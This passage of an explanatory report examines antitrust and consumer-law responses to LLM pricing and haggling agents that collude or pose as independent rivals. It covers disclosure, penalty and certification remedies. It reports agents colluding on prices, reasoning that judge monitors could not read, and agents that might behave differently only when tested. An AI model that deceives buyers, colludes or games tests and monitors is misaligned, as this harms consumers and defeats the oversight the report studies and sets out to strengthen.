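California's rule covers all products and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more persons, that relies on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, as published by Public.Law, makes it unlawful to use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else into adopting its recommendations. Sharing software is therefore not an offence in itself. An earlier draft would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) notes that legislators dropped this.

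The new law also makes cases easier to start. In federal court, a plaintiff alleging a conspiracy generally has to state facts that exclude the possibility of independent action. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that a plaintiff suing under California's antitrust statute no longer has to do this. The plaintiff must still prove the agreement later, so suspicious offers may now be enough to start a case without being enough to win it. A companion law raises the maximum criminal penalty for companies to $6 million and adds civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

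New York's rule is narrower, restricting only software that helps landlords coordinate residential rents. It took effect in December 2025, and a court has since partly blocked it. A landlord may still run software on data from its own properties if it doesn't share the data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025). RealPage argued that the law restricts free speech. Around the end of September 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed and granted a preliminary injunction, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state's attorney general asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage was opposing that request in late October.

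A separate New York law requires businesses to tell consumers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It would cover a van dealer whose agent sets prices this way, but wouldn't require the dealer to disclose that it also controls two apparent rivals.

### The position in the European Union

The EU's ban on cartels, in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers both agreements between firms and concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Firms may still watch their competitors and adapt to them. In its *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. That standard is demanding for a screen, because a shared model or ordinary competition could often explain parallel behavior.

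The Court's 2016 *Eturas* judgment is closer to the case of dealers who share a vendor. Lithuanian travel agencies used a common booking system, and its administrator sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court held that national courts may presume that an agency took part if it knew of the message, unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the cap to the authorities or rebutted the presumption in some other way. Van dealers could face a similar presumption if they learn that their vendor has set the same price floor in all their agents and they say nothing.

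Agents that reach high prices only by watching one another are still the difficult case in Europe too. Riemer and colleagues describe tacit collusion as largely legal in the world's major economies.

### One principal behind several agents

If one dealer secretly controls A, B and C, there may be no second firm to conspire with. The rules on shared algorithms tend to have the same gap. The RealPage judgment restricts data that passes between properties with different owners, and it treats properties as having one owner if the same person controls them directly or indirectly. California's definition requires two or more persons, and its text leaves unclear whether three companies with one owner count as three persons. But a passage quoted by Paul Weiss describes the rule as aimed at separate firms that share an algorithm.

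Consumer law fits this case better because it concerns what the buyer was led to believe. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and the FTC counts a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans misleading actions and omissions. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes a trader posing as a consumer, which an agent does when it pretends to be a rival private buyer.

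This changes what the overseer has to prove. The deception lies in the impression that three dealers are competing for the sale, not in the demand for 14,000 dollars, since even an unreasonable demand is not a false statement. The overseer needs evidence that one person controls the agents, that the buyer had reason to think otherwise, and that the belief was likely to affect the purchase. Company records and copies of the screens the buyer saw may be enough. The overseer does not need to show that A held out to help B, although evidence that buyers paid more would help show that the deception mattered.

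### Comparing the responses

A marketplace operator can change how agents and buyers meet without proving that anyone broke the law. The table compares the main proposals. No published experiment appears to have tested any of them on agents that haggle with people.

| Response | Evidence | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose common ownership | Removes a false belief, but nobody has measured the effect on prices | Low if the operator knows who receives the money | Owners can hide behind other people's names |
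| Disclose the base model | Shared models linked bids only weakly in auctions | Low, but each update needs a new notice | Tells buyers little about coordination |
| Show independence cues | Proposed after an experiment on opinions | Some design work and more effort for buyers | A wrong label would help a disguised team |
| Limit what agents see | Lower prices in simulated posted-price markets | Sellers may miss rivals' price cuts | Can weaken honest competition |
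| Change the instructions | Mixed results that depend on the model | Very low | Dealers can change them back |
| Penalise overcharges | Prices near the competitive level in a small simulation | The overseer has to estimate a competitive price | The estimate may be wrong |
| Certify behaviour | Simulations support the argument, but no full scheme exists | High, especially for small dealers | Agents may behave differently after the test |

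Ownership is the most useful thing to disclose, because buyers can then see how many independent decision-makers they are comparing. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, two software engineers, Jain and Kiran (2025), propose that firms also disclose the instructions they give to pricing agents. They had two Gemini agents choose how much of two products to make. With neutral instructions about efficiency, each agent specialised in one product after two rounds, while aggressive instructions led to partial specialisation after five. This was a small demonstration with ten rounds per setup, and specialising can also be efficient. Giving a regulator access to instructions would be safer than publishing them, because rivals could use published price floors to coordinate.

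Lee and Lee suggest that an interface show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and when they reuse the same evidence. They also propose firewalls that stop an agent from changing its view merely because another agent has, and a short pause to reflect when people are quickly coming to share the agents' view. In the van market, a label might read "A and B have the same owner", and the pause might come when a buyer is about to accept B's offer soon after A's refusal. If the operator hasn't checked thoroughly, it should say "no common owner found" instead of "independent", because a disguised team labelled "independent" would be more persuasive than one with no label.

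Limits on what agents see should be selective. Hiding one agent's past prices from the other lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' simulated market, but a van seller that never learns of a rival's lower offer has less reason to improve its own. An operator could keep price floors, instructions and private conversations from rival agents while letting buyers share any offer they choose with other sellers. The RealPage judgment similarly distinguishes public from nonpublic data.

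### Warnings, penalties and a new seller

A September 2026 study, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three remedies in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used. All agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows the results for the instructions that had produced the highest prices, with seven runs per condition. The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

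| Condition | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty for overcharging | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty reduced the profit that each agent saw:

profit shown = actual profit − (chance of detection × accumulated overcharge)

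The chance of detection rose with the average price, so agents that kept prices high lost more. The agents were not given the formula and observed only that high prices had become less profitable. Setting this penalty requires knowing the competitive and monopoly prices, which are available in a simulation but not in a negotiation over a van.

The third seller drew its prices at random around the old competitive level of 1.47. Adding it lowered prices most, but some of that drop was the ordinary effect of having one more competitor. The competitive benchmark with three sellers was also lower, at 1.38, and the other two sellers priced below even that. An operator could attract another genuine dealer but could hardly justify running a fake one, which would deceive buyers just as a disguised team does.

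Riemer and colleagues had less success when they tested similar remedies on a small DeepSeek model (7 billion parameters), with 20 runs for each remedy. Agents instructed only to maximise profit charged 1.67 on average. When also told to avoid collusion, they charged 1.90 and earned less. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised the average to 2.07. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions, so the failure may come from the small model's limited ability. Fines barely helped when the small model was instructed to act as a warden and impose them, as the average price was still 1.64. An overseer should therefore test a new instruction on the dealer's actual model and check prices as well as profits, because prices can rise even when profits fall.

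### Certification before use

Riemer and colleagues argue that agents which reason before acting should have to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions, because neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's reasoning reliably reveals an intention to collude. To demonstrate this for reasoning, they altered the small model's activations while it was running. The profit index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78 depending on the alteration, yet a language model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. A panel of seven judge models couldn't track the change either. Because the researchers altered the activations deliberately, the experiment shows that reasoning can be uninformative, but not that it usually is.

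They propose four principles for a certificate:

- The test scenarios should stay off the public internet and change often.
- The examiner should measure prices and profits, and require sensible prices close to the competitive level.
- The agent should face many kinds of counterpart, including copies of itself and known colluders.
- The certificate should cover one fixed set of instructions and lapse if the firm changes them or retrains the model.

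The last principle would be expensive for dealers who adjust their instructions every week. A broad certificate for a base model would be cheaper, but the same model can behave very differently under different instructions. An agent might also detect that it is being tested and price competitively only then. Riemer and colleagues suggest looking for signs of this in the model's activations, which requires access that most overseers lack.

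For agents that haggle, a marketplace could start with a narrower certificate that doesn't require a competitive price as a benchmark. The marketplace would test whether an agent refuses profitable deals only when a particular partner is present, and whether figures that a buyer gives to one agent appear in another's offers. Passing would rule out some forms of coordination under the tested conditions, but it would not show that the agent's prices are competitive.

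American enforcers already use a simpler kind of certificate. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a property company that the department accused in the same rent case, restricts the company's use of outside pricing software. If the vendor is not RealPage or one of its resellers, Willow Bridge must obtain and submit the vendor's certification that the product follows the rules on data and features. This gives regulators a precedent for holding vendors accountable for their products, but the certificate covers how the software is built and what data it uses, not how it behaves in a test.

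### The risk of punishing ordinary competition

Any of these measures could catch sellers who are only responding to their rivals. Suppose a buyer tells C that B has offered $11,950, and C comes down from $12,500 to $11,900. If C's dealer fears that a quick response will look like coordination, C may stay at $12,500, and the buyer loses a better offer. Judge Breyer accepted that parallel high prices are undesirable, but saw no workable court order that would stop firms from taking their rivals' likely reactions into account.

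Riemer and colleagues reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people only because it is difficult and unstable, and that AI agents remove the difficulty. They would presume that a firm using such agents intends to collude and make it prove otherwise. Their argument explains why regulators might want to act, but it doesn't solve Breyer's problem. An operator can make an agent ignore its rivals by hiding their prices, but the agent would then ignore their price cuts too. The presumption would also burden many innocent firms when coordination is rare. In the example with 10,000 pairs, applying it only to the pairs that the screen marked would still force 490 independent pairs to prove their innocence.

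Orders can avoid much of this by restricting private information and joint plans instead of reactions. An operator can forbid B's agent to receive C's price floor, or to agree with A on who will hold out, and still let it match any price that a buyer reports. Such orders do little to stop tacit coordination through public prices. Changing the market for everyone, for example by bringing in more dealers or delaying the publication of completed sales, is a safer way to address that than penalising one seller for a response that an honest competitor might also have made.
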